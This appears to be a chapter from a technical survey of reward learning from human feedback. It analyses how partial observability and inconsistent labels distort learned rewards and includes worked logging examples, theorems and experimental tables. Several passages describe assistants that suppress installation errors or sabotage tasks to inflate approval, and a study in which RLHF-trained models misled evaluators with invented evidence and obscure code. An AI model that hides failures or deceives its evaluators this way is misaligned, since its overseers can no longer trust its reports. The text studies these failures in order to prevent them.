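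Lang and colleagues measure the gap between a trajectory's apparent return, G_obs, and its true return, G, with two quantities. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). A hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4 − (−4) = 8. A working installation with a clean log has an underestimation error of 6 − 4 = 2, because the owner suspects a hidden failure.

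Now suppose that installations work half the time, and that the assistant can also produce a detailed log. This leaves her nothing to guess, but reading it costs her 0.5 whatever the outcome, so success is worth 5.5 and failure −3.5. Averaging over outcomes gives these values for three policies:

| Policy | J | J_obs | Average E⁺ | Average E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
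| Suppressed errors | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detailed log | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The plain log is best for her, but standard training selects the policy that suppresses errors. This is an example of deceptive inflation, which a policy exhibits when its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

If the designer disables suppression, training can go wrong in another way. Suppose the owner still suspects that a clean log hides a failure one time in five. The detailed log now has the highest J_obs, so the assistant makes her read pages of evidence she would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which occurs when a policy has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference policy. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the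 whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that these are the only two ways the problem can appear when observations are deterministic. If a policy π* is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and a policy π_obs is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof uses the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for every trajectory. For every policy, J_obs − J therefore equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J must grow. Either the overestimation error rises along with J_obs, or the underestimation error falls along with J. In the table, J_obs − J is −1 for the plain log, 3 for suppressed errors and 0 for the detailed log.

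The theorem doesn't measure how much harm results, and the two errors alone don't show whether a policy is good. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overestimates the optimal policy, and others in which the evaluator underestimates a suboptimal one. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

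Making the owner more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If q is the probability of success that she assigns to a clean log, J_obs is 10q − 4 for suppressed errors, 5q − 3.5 for the plain log and 1 for the detailed log. The plain log beats suppression only when q is below 0.1 and beats the detailed log only when q is above 0.9, so no fixed belief leads standard training to choose it. Lang and colleagues find the same problem in a task where an assistant has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The assistant should stop after the driver if the second installation succeeds less than a third of the time. But as long as success is possible, standard training never teaches it to stop, whatever the evaluator believes about a silent log.

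The problem would disappear if she always knew which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about it. She would then value a clean log at 6 from an assistant with plain logging and at 1 from one that suppresses errors, and J_obs would equal J for both. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, since she would have to update her beliefs every time training changed the policy.

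### What her choices leave open

Part of the failure comes from misspecification, since the standard learner assumes full sight. Suppose instead that the learner knows B exactly. It can then work out from the owner's choices that a clean log is worth 7 more than an error. If we set the value of a visible failure at −3, the returns of a working installation, x, and of a hidden failure, y, must satisfy

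0.8x + 0.2y = 4.

The true returns of 6 and −4 satisfy this equation, but so do 7 and −8, and so do 1 and 16. Hiding a failure is much worse than showing it if the returns are 7 and −8, but hiding it is the best thing the assistant can do if they are 1 and 16. The owner would make the same choices in all three cases, so no amount of feedback about these logs can distinguish them.

The general result uses two ideas from linear algebra. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the expected return of every observation the same. Here it consists of multiples of one change, which adds 1 to the return of a working installation and subtracts 4 from that of a hidden failure, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. The other idea is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce by adding up rewards over states. If Γ is the map from reward functions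 to return functions, this set is its image, im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits the choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. They call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. With full sight B is the identity matrix, so only the constant remains. Unlike potential shaping, a change of this kind can reverse the best policy.

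Modelling the owner's beliefs correctly can therefore lead to a worse policy than standard training does if the learner then picks the wrong return function. A learner that settled on 1 and 16 would rank a failed installation above a successful one. If the assistant could sabotage the installation and suppress the error, the true return would be −4 every time, while the policy found by standard training averages 1. Lang and colleagues give their own example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training does.

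The ambiguity vanishes when ker B and im Γ have only zero in common, which the detailed logs can bring about. The owner's choices show that a failure with a detailed log is worth 0.5 less than one with a plain log, so the extra reading lowers the value by 0.5. They also show that a success with a detailed log is worth 5.5, so a working installation alone is worth 6. The only solution to the equation for the clean log is then y = −4. This works because the extra reading lowers the value by the same amount after success and failure, a restriction of the kind im Γ expresses. If the amounts could differ, the learner could not separate the effect of reading from the value of the program, and the ambiguity would return.

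### Slightly wrong beliefs

Nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs to the last decimal place. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, a small error in the assumed belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If the matrix is wrong by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × size of G × Q,

where Q is a polynomial in two quantities, the size of B and the difficulty of inverting it, both measured on im Γ. A similar bound limits the return lost by the resulting policy.

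The bound can be loose when Q is large. Suppose the owner believes a clean log means success with probability 0.8, but the learner assumes she believes 0.75. With the detailed logs available, the learner solves 0.75 × 6 + 0.25y = 4 and gets y = −2 instead of −4. A hidden failure now appears better than a visible one, so the assistant goes back to suppressing errors. This reversal occurs once the assumed probability falls below about 0.78. The owner gives a hidden failure a probability of only 0.2 when she sees a clean log, so the learner must divide by a small number to find its value, which magnifies any mistake.

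Lang and colleagues tested the approach in two tiny simulated tasks. In the CUDA task, the log normally reports whether the second installation succeeded or failed, but the assistant can suppress the errors. In the other task, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default log for NumPy reports only errors, while a verbose log also reports success but burdens the evaluator. In both tasks, a log with no message about the second installation is therefore ambiguous, because the assistant may not have attempted it.

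They fitted rewards to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories. A standard learner assumed that the evaluator could see everything, while a belief-aware learner used the correct belief matrix.

| Task | Chance of success | What the evaluator makes of silence | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 50% hidden failure | suppresses errors | suppresses errors | attempt, with errors shown |
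| CUDA | 0.1 | 90% hidden failure | attempts, with errors shown | stops after the driver | stop after the driver |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 90% quiet success | stops after Python | attempts, default log | attempt, default log |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 10% quiet success | attempts, verbose log | attempts, default log | attempt, default log |

The standard learner failed in all four cases, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs succeeded in three. In the third row, the standard learner skipped NumPy because the trusting evaluator gave it credit for an installation it never attempted. The remaining failure, in the first row, has a theoretical explanation. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, so the evaluator's choices determine only the average value of the two outcomes. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues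 attribute the correct result there to luck. The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy task, as it did with the detailed logs.

The experiments confirm the algebra, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in practice. A formula simulated the evaluator, and the learner was given the evaluator's exact probabilities instead of a sample of clicks. It was also given B, which it would otherwise have had to estimate.

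### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix needs a probability for every possible trajectory after every possible observation. No evaluator thinks this way about a long task, and no designer could write the matrix down. Lang and Forré replace it with beliefs about features, the properties that people care about. Each trajectory ξ has a list of true feature strengths, λ(ξ). Each observation o has a list of the strengths that the evaluator believes are present, ε(o). If R lists the value of each feature to her,

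return of ξ = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ, and feedback on o = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

For the installation, the features could be a working program (with a value of 6), a visible error (−3), a hidden error (−4) and a long log to read (−0.5). For a clean log, the owner believes the strengths of these features are 0.8, 0, 0.2 and 0, in that order.

This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person scores blocks of code based on the features security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a vulnerability in one block and believes that the others have none. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero throughout the data, so a learner could assign that feature any value, even a positive one, and still match her scores.

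Adding one block whose vulnerability she does notice solves the problem as long as the learner can model her mistake, although she still misreads the earlier block. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability −5. She gives −3 to the vulnerable block she understood and 2 to the one she misread. A learner with a correct model of what she noticed can recover −5 from the first score and account for the second. If the learner's model instead had her noticing both vulnerabilities, the two blocks would have the same features but different scores. A least-squares fit would average the scores to −0.5, which puts the value of a vulnerability at −2.5.

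Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if its ambiguity vanishes. This happens if the true feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the feedback data. To meet this condition, the data must contain enough variety in the evaluator's beliefs, which can matter more than whether each belief is correct. Designers can also reduce the amount of feedback the learner needs by using prior knowledge about R, such as knowing that two features have equal and opposite values for everyone.

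The designer still has to know which features the evaluator uses. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with the idea of covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other allows. If the designer's model is complete and covers the evaluator's true one, every reward in the designer's model that matches her feedback gives the correct return function, even if she has never thought in terms of the designer's features.

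A linear translation between models is one way to ensure covering. Suppose the owner cares only about whether the laptop is usable and how much trouble she has had. If "trouble" is a fixed weighted sum of visible errors, hidden errors and long logs, and her belief about trouble is the same weighted sum of her beliefs about those three, the four-feature model covers hers. A richer model covers more evaluators, but its ambiguity is at least as large as that of any model it covers. The designer therefore needs a model rich enough to cover the evaluator's and restricted enough to be complete.

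Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model. Researchers have found that linear maps can extract many human-recognisable concepts from these representations, which gives some reason to expect that a translation exists. It is less clear whether the translation would also reproduce people's mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré present the idea as a preliminary proposal that still needs empirical work.

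### When the learner has limited sight

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent can see the full state and only the evaluator's view is limited. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot see the full state. They use "belief" to mean the learner's own estimate of the hidden state, which may include things like the user's goals.

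Suppose the owner checks the laptop itself while the learner has only the log. She compares two runs with clean logs, one a success and the other a hidden failure, and almost always prefers the success. A learner that scores logs must give both runs the same score, so it predicts that she will choose at random. If one run began with a warning about disk space, the learner could do better by tracking the history. At each step it would use a model of the laptop's behavior to predict the probability of each hidden state, then adjust those probabilities according to how well each state explains the latest log line.

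The learner has to estimate that model too, and its errors carry over from one step to the next. They distort the beliefs, then the features that the learner assigns to each trajectory, and finally the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that under certain conditions the average error in the beliefs after t steps is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) must be below 1.

Here c grows with the error in the model. κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the environment starts from different states, and κ_Φ does the same for the observations that different states produce. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the bound never exceeds 2c. If κ_P drops to 0.5, α is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. An environment in which early events have lasting effects tends to fail the condition, because its next state depends heavily on the present one.

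Their bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks as people make more comparisons and two that don't, one caused by the inexact model of the environment and the other by the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. A better model of the environment would reduce the error that model causes, but when the evaluator is poorly informed, the learner needs a better model of what the evaluator thinks.

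### Approval without improvement

The theory predicts that training on human feedback can make wrong behaviour more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models of about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

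Training raised people's approval rate by 9.4 or 6.0 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. The share of correct outputs barely rose. If a correct output has a return of 1 and a wrong one 0, the approval rate corresponds to J_obs and the share of correct outputs to J. By the identity above, overestimation minus underestimation must have grown by almost as much as the approval rate did. Wen and colleagues also measured how often people accepted wrong outputs, using only tasks that both versions of the model got wrong.

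| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained model invented more persuasive evidence for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

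When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This supports the view that the flawed reward caused the models to mislead people.

The experiment fits the general idea better than the exact model. Nothing was hidden from the evaluators of the passages, but they lacked the time to check everything. Nobody measured the evaluators' beliefs, so the results do not show that their approval followed expected return. The feedback used in training also came from other sources. One reward model for the questions learned from judges with no time limit, and the reward for the programs was an automatic check that Wen and colleagues designed to imitate their evaluators. Its results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person and another. Wen and colleagues did not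 vary the evaluators' skill, and more capable people, or people with more time, might have been harder to mislead.

### The objection that nobody knows the belief matrix

Belief-aware learning is difficult because both the reward function and the evaluator's beliefs are unknown. In the installation example, the detailed logs identified the return of a hidden failure only because q was known to be 0.8. If q could also be 0.5, the same choices would also fit a return of 2, which would make hiding failures the right policy.

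One reply is that a learner must assume some belief matrix. Standard training assumes the identity matrix, meaning the evaluator is always right about what happened. This is certainly false for a person who reads only a log, and a rough estimate of her beliefs may be closer to the truth. The reply is reasonable, but a rough estimate doesn't guarantee a better policy, since assuming 0.75 instead of 0.8 was enough to bring back the suppression of errors.

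Lang and colleagues suggest either deriving the matrix from a prior over policies, assuming the evaluator updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, or training a model to predict her beliefs. The first option requires the designer to specify the evaluator's prior, and people often depart from Bayes' rule. With covering, the designer needs only a model that includes the true one, but can't verify that it does without knowing something about the evaluator's beliefs.

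Another solution is to give the owner more information. Lang and colleagues propose combining many easily obtained judgements of partial observations with a few that take more effort and are based on full observation. If the owner inspects the laptop after some of the clean logs, she can compare a hidden failure directly with a visible one. She will prefer the hidden failure 27% of the time, which gives log-odds of −1 and implies a return of −4 for the hidden failure. This calculation doesn't require knowing how she interprets a clean log. They also propose letting her ask the system what happened, but this depends on honest answers, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee them.

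## Labels that no single reward function explains

The human models described so far score options by different quantities, such as return or regret, but each assigns every option a single number and puts the difference between two numbers into the same logistic formula. Real labels may not fit this formula for any choice of numbers, in which case replacing return with regret can't help. A simple check on the choice probabilities shows whether suitable numbers exist.

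### The cycle test

Suppose the robot's owner prefers clip A to clip B at odds of 2 to 1, and clip B to clip C at the same odds. If the difference between two clips' scores equals the log of the odds, A scores log 2 higher than B and B scores log 2 higher than C, so A scores log 4 higher than C. She should then prefer A to C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If she prefers A to C at odds of only 2 to 1, no scores can match all three odds, even though the clips she chooses more often still give a clear order of A, B, C.

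Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general condition. Write ℓ_AB for the log-odds of preferring A to B, so that ℓ_BA = −ℓ_AB. Scores that reproduce all the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, for example

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0.

If scores exist, this sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which is 0. Conversely, if every loop sums to 0, we can construct scores by giving one clip a score of 0 and adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to each other clip. Two chains that lead to the same clip form a loop, so they give the same score. For the owner above, the loop sums to log 2 + log 2 − log 2, or about 0.69.

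The test works only if the comparisons contain loops. If the owner never compares A with C, any answers about A versus B and B versus C fit some set of scores perfectly, so the test can't detect a problem.

Pukdee and colleagues express the same condition as a factorisation. Scores exist if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that people compared,

P(A wins and B loses) / P(B wins and A loses) = h(A) / h(B).

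Here h is the exponential of the score, so a consistent owner with odds of 2, 2 and 4 to 1 has h equal to 4, 2 and 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this condition holds automatically if the winner and loser of each pair are drawn independently from separate distributions, as when a developer uses one program to write good responses and another to write bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, a response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores log 3, or 1.10. If a developer instead creates each winner by editing the loser, the two are closely linked, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data.

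### What the fit converges to

A program can fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the labels pass the test. Pukdee and colleagues show that its loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average, over all comparisons, of

KL(observed choice probability ‖ fitted choice probability).

The KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. With unlimited data, the program finds the scores whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the observed probabilities. This is called a projection, and it weights each pair by how often people compared it.

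The owner whose odds are 2 to 1 for all three pairs prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C 67% of the time each. If she compares the pairs equally often, the fit predicts 61% for A over B and for B over C, and 72% for A over C. If she compares A with C ten times as often as each other pair, the predictions change to 59% and 67%, and the inferred reward gap between A and B shrinks from 0.47 to 0.36, even though her preferences haven't changed.

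Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two sources of labels designed to have the same projection, only one of which was consistent with a set of scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target for both sources. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the consistent source and 6.6 for the inconsistent one. The theory implies that some of the error for the inconsistent source would remain however much data they added.

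### Flaws that are hard to notice

Why would labels fail the test? Xing's explanation is that people have limited attention. In his model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are

ℓ = η + β × Δ.

Δ is the true gap, the difference in reward that the evaluator would assign after considering everything relevant. β is an attention multiplier, which acts as a rationality parameter that may differ from pair to pair. η is a default, which covers habits such as favouring the clip on the left or the more fluent answer.

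The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person decides how closely to look by maximising her expected payoff minus κ times the information she acquires. At the optimum, the log-odds that she chooses an option equal the log-odds of her overall tendency to choose it plus the payoff difference divided by κ, so β = 1/κ. This result describes her choices given the evidence that happens to be present. Xing applies the formula to overall choice frequencies, and presents this step as an assumption motivated but not proved by the theory.

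Suppose two clips differ in return by 0.3, and the difference is easy to see, so β = 1. In a second pair, the returns differ by 3 because one robot has stored raw chicken above the salad, but the fridge is open for only a second, so β = 0.1. With no default, the log-odds of choosing the better clip are 0.3 for both pairs, and the owner picks it 57% of the time. A standard learner therefore infers the same small gap for both pairs, even though the hidden flaw makes the second gap ten times larger.

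If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the labels pass the cycle test and the scores are the true rewards multiplied by β. When β varies, the labels generally fail the test, and the fitted scores can be in the wrong order. Suppose clips A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In B and C the robot loads the dishwasher in the same way, except that it leaves a cup behind in C, so the difference is obvious. In A it washes the dishes by hand, which gives a better result but is hard to compare with either B or C. Let e be a small positive number.

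| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds for the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | e | e |
| B and C | 1 | 5e | 5e |
| A and C | 2 | e/2 | e |

The owner picks the better clip more often than not in every pair. But the log-odds around the loop sum to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores fit exactly. For choices this close to even, the KL divergence is about one eighth of the squared difference in log-odds, and the fit is approximately a least-squares fit. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, it spreads the discrepancy of 5e equally among them, changing each gap by 5e/3:

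- A − B becomes e − 5e/3 = −2e/3
- B − C becomes 5e − 5e/3 = 10e/3
- A − C becomes e + 5e/3 = 8e/3

With C's score set to 0, B scores 3.33e and A scores 2.67e. The learner ranks B above A because B beats C easily.

Xing confirms that the reversal also occurs at e = 0.4. The owner then prefers A to B 60% of the time, but the fit predicts that she prefers B to A 53% of the time. If she compares A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first again. The problem barely affects the training loss. At e = 0.1, the average loss with the best scores is only about half a percent above the minimum that any model could reach.

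More labels don't correct the reversal, and low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose the learner only has to decide which of two clips is better, when the gap is either δ or −δ. If attention is β, the better clip wins each comparison with probability of about 1/2 + βδ/4, so after n labels it leads by about nβδ/2 votes on average. Chance moves the vote difference by about √n. The average lead exceeds this only when n is greater than 4/(βδ)², so the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(βδ)². Xing proves a lower bound of this form for every method. If βδ = 1, a majority vote needs 11 labels for an error rate of 5%. If attention is ten times lower, it needs about 1,080, and every method needs at least 324.

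This also complicates the usual advice to ask about pairs on which the learner expects an even split. An even split is informative when two clips are close in reward and the owner is looking carefully. If her attention is zero, her answers are just as unpredictable but contain no information about the reward. It is better to increase her attention, for instance by giving her more time or slowing the clip when the fridge opens. In the example, raising the multiplier to 5e for all three pairs would make the log-odds 5e, 5e and 10e, which pass the test and give the right order.

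Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores are right, because comparisons alone can't separate defaults and attention from reward. Suppose the owner has a default of 1.5 in favour of clips with a familiar routine over clips without one, whatever else happens in them. The default adds the same amount to every familiar clip's score, so the loops still sum to zero. If attention is 1, a familiar routine whose reward is 1 lower than an unfamiliar one's will still score higher.

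### Several evaluators behind one set of labels

Labels can also fail the test when every evaluator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people share the house. One ranks the clips A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Their pooled labels favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each at odds of 2 to 1. The log-odds around the loop sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08, and the best fit gives all three clips the same score.

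A less clear-cut disagreement can also produce labels that no single reward function explains. Suppose one owner follows the Bradley-Terry model with returns of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, while her husband doesn't care and clicks at random. Their pooled log-odds are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C. A consistent set of scores would require 1.60 for A over C, the sum of the other two.

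Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats a randomly chosen one.

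The reason is that at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. (Regularisation shifts this slightly without affecting the order.) For an option with score r, the predicted number is the sum of σ(r − r_b) over the other options b. This sum rises with r, so options that win more often get higher scores. This also explains the dishwasher reversal. At e = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so B gets the higher score.

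Borda count ignores how strongly each person prefers one option to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from customers who mostly come from high-income families. The company asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% have high incomes, and the information has a value of 10 to each low-income student and −1 to each of the others, who waste time reading it. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

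Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if people's opinions of each option vary around its average in the same way, independently for each option. In general, however, no algorithm can recover the order of average utility from such comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, everyone would give the same answers if the information were worth only 2 to a low-income student, even though its average value would then be −0.4. Even if every majority favours the option with higher average utility, Borda count can still put the options in another order. One argument for Borda count is that a rule sensitive to intensity gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous.

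Evaluators can also gain by lying under Borda count. Suppose three members of a household rank the clips A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 3/5 of the votes against B and all of them against C, for an average of 0.8. B wins 2/5 against A and all of them against C, for an average of 0.7, so A comes first. If the two supporters of B pretend to prefer C to A, A wins only 3/5 against C and its average falls to 0.6. B's average stays at 0.7, so the robot learns to behave as in clip B.

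One response is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. An option that people disagree about gets a wide distribution, and a cautious designer can train on a low percentile of it instead of the mean.

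They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which evaluators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model and training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
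|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over score levels, both, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low percentile helped because harmful but helpful responses got high scores under one criterion and low scores under the other. The benefit came from this cautious scoring, since the same model did worse than the standard one when scored by its mean. The test covered only the reward models' choices between given responses, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with those models.

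### What an even split can mean

A wide distribution of scores shows that labels vary, but not why. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes the possible reasons with three quantities for each pair of options: the average preference, how much stable opinions differ between people, and the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the interface allowed it. The paper proves that anonymous forced-choice labels determine only the average preference. For example, if 70% of labels favour A, anywhere from 0% to 60% of the answers could come from people who have no preference and pick at random.

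Three very different groups can produce an even split:

| What lies behind the split | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with herself when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's answer varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Random variation calls for averaging over more labels, stable disagreement calls for separate reward functions, and a lack of preference calls for a different question. Asking each person the same question twice reveals stable disagreement, because its variance is twice the difference between the first two columns. A "no preference" button reveals when people have no preference. A designer needs both to tell the three cases apart, and Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating questions for only a small part of the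 data. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her stable opinion. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent would make the disagreement look more stable than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that matched their assumptions.

A learner that fits separate reward functions must also find out which types of evaluator exist. Suppose half of a large group rank three clips A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in another group all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them. Rankings of all three clips can, because nobody in the first group ranks B first. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports more generally that a learner needs rankings of three or more responses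 to identify the types of evaluator.

Recording who gave each label helps for the same reason. In the first group, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people.

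If such information exists, the learner can assume a small number of evaluator types and alternate between two steps. It estimates how likely each evaluator is to belong to each type, given the current reward functions, then refits each type's reward function with the labels weighted by those probabilities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), another survey, describes versions that train a separate policy for each type instead of a reward function. This replaces one compromise with several personalised systems, but it doesn't determine what a robot should do in a kitchen shared by people of different types.

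### Preferences with no score behind them

One person can also have circular preferences, unlike the people in the earlier examples, whose preferences were consistent and whose labels failed to fit one reward function because of limited attention or pooling. Suppose the owner judges clips by speed, quietness and thoroughness. From best to worst, the clips rank A, B, C on speed, B, C, A on quietness, and C, A, B on thoroughness. If she usually prefers the clip that is better on two of the three criteria, she usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, just as the household of three did. More time to look at the clips wouldn't change her preferences, and the labels can't be separated by person because they all come from her.

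Kaufmann and colleagues note that most theoretical work rules out such cycles by assuming a score, and they call this a decisive disadvantage. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the assumption. It trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, instead of a reward model, which scores a single response. It then looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other, meaning that people prefer its responses at least half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each propose a response and the preferred response wins.

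If the owner's choices match each of her circular preferences two-thirds of the time, a robot that always behaves as in clip A loses to one that always behaves as in clip C in two-thirds of comparisons. The equilibrium is to choose each of the three behaviours a third of the time, because no other robot can beat this mixture more than half the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the three clips equal scores, so it rates always choosing A as highly as the mixture.

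The method also solves the dishwasher example, where no preferences were circular. A beats both B and C more often than not, so the equilibrium is always to choose A. The method doesn't help with the Pell Grant example, because most customers prefer a chatbot that doesn't mention the grant.

A general preference model has more to learn than a score model. For 1,000 clips, it has 499,500 free numbers, one for each pair, while a score model has 999, although neural networks reduce both by sharing features. Its goal also depends on how often a policy wins, regardless of by how much. Suppose loading everything onto one tray succeeds three times in ten, with a return of 100 for success and 0 for failure, while carrying the cups alone always returns 1. Loading the tray has an expected return of 30, but if the owner compares the outcomes with β = 1, she prefers the tray's outcome only 0.3 × 1 +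 0.7 × 0.27 = 49% of the time, so the equilibrium policy carries the cups.

Defenders of scalar reward can cite a proof of when it is enough. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) consider a person's preferences over histories of what an agent observes and does, and over lotteries over such histories. They prove that a reward for each step, with a discount that may depend on the step, represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

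| Axiom | What it requires | Who would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | Someone who can't compare a kind evening with a fair one |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | The owner with three criteria |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change her preference | Someone who pays extra for certainty |
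| Continuity | Some lottery between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the middle one | Someone who accepts no risk of a house fire, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount | Someone who prefers jazz to folk, except just after jazz |

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and they guarantee a score for each whole history. The fifth allows the score to be a discounted sum of rewards for single steps. Without it, one can still define a reward as the change in score at each step, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before.

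Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences. On this view, a robot should help the owner decide how much speed, quietness and thoroughness matter to her, rather than imitate her cycle. This is reasonable if the designer can ask her. A learner with only her labels has to choose between a score that misrepresents her choices and a preference model that reproduces them, and the axioms don't determine which would serve her better.

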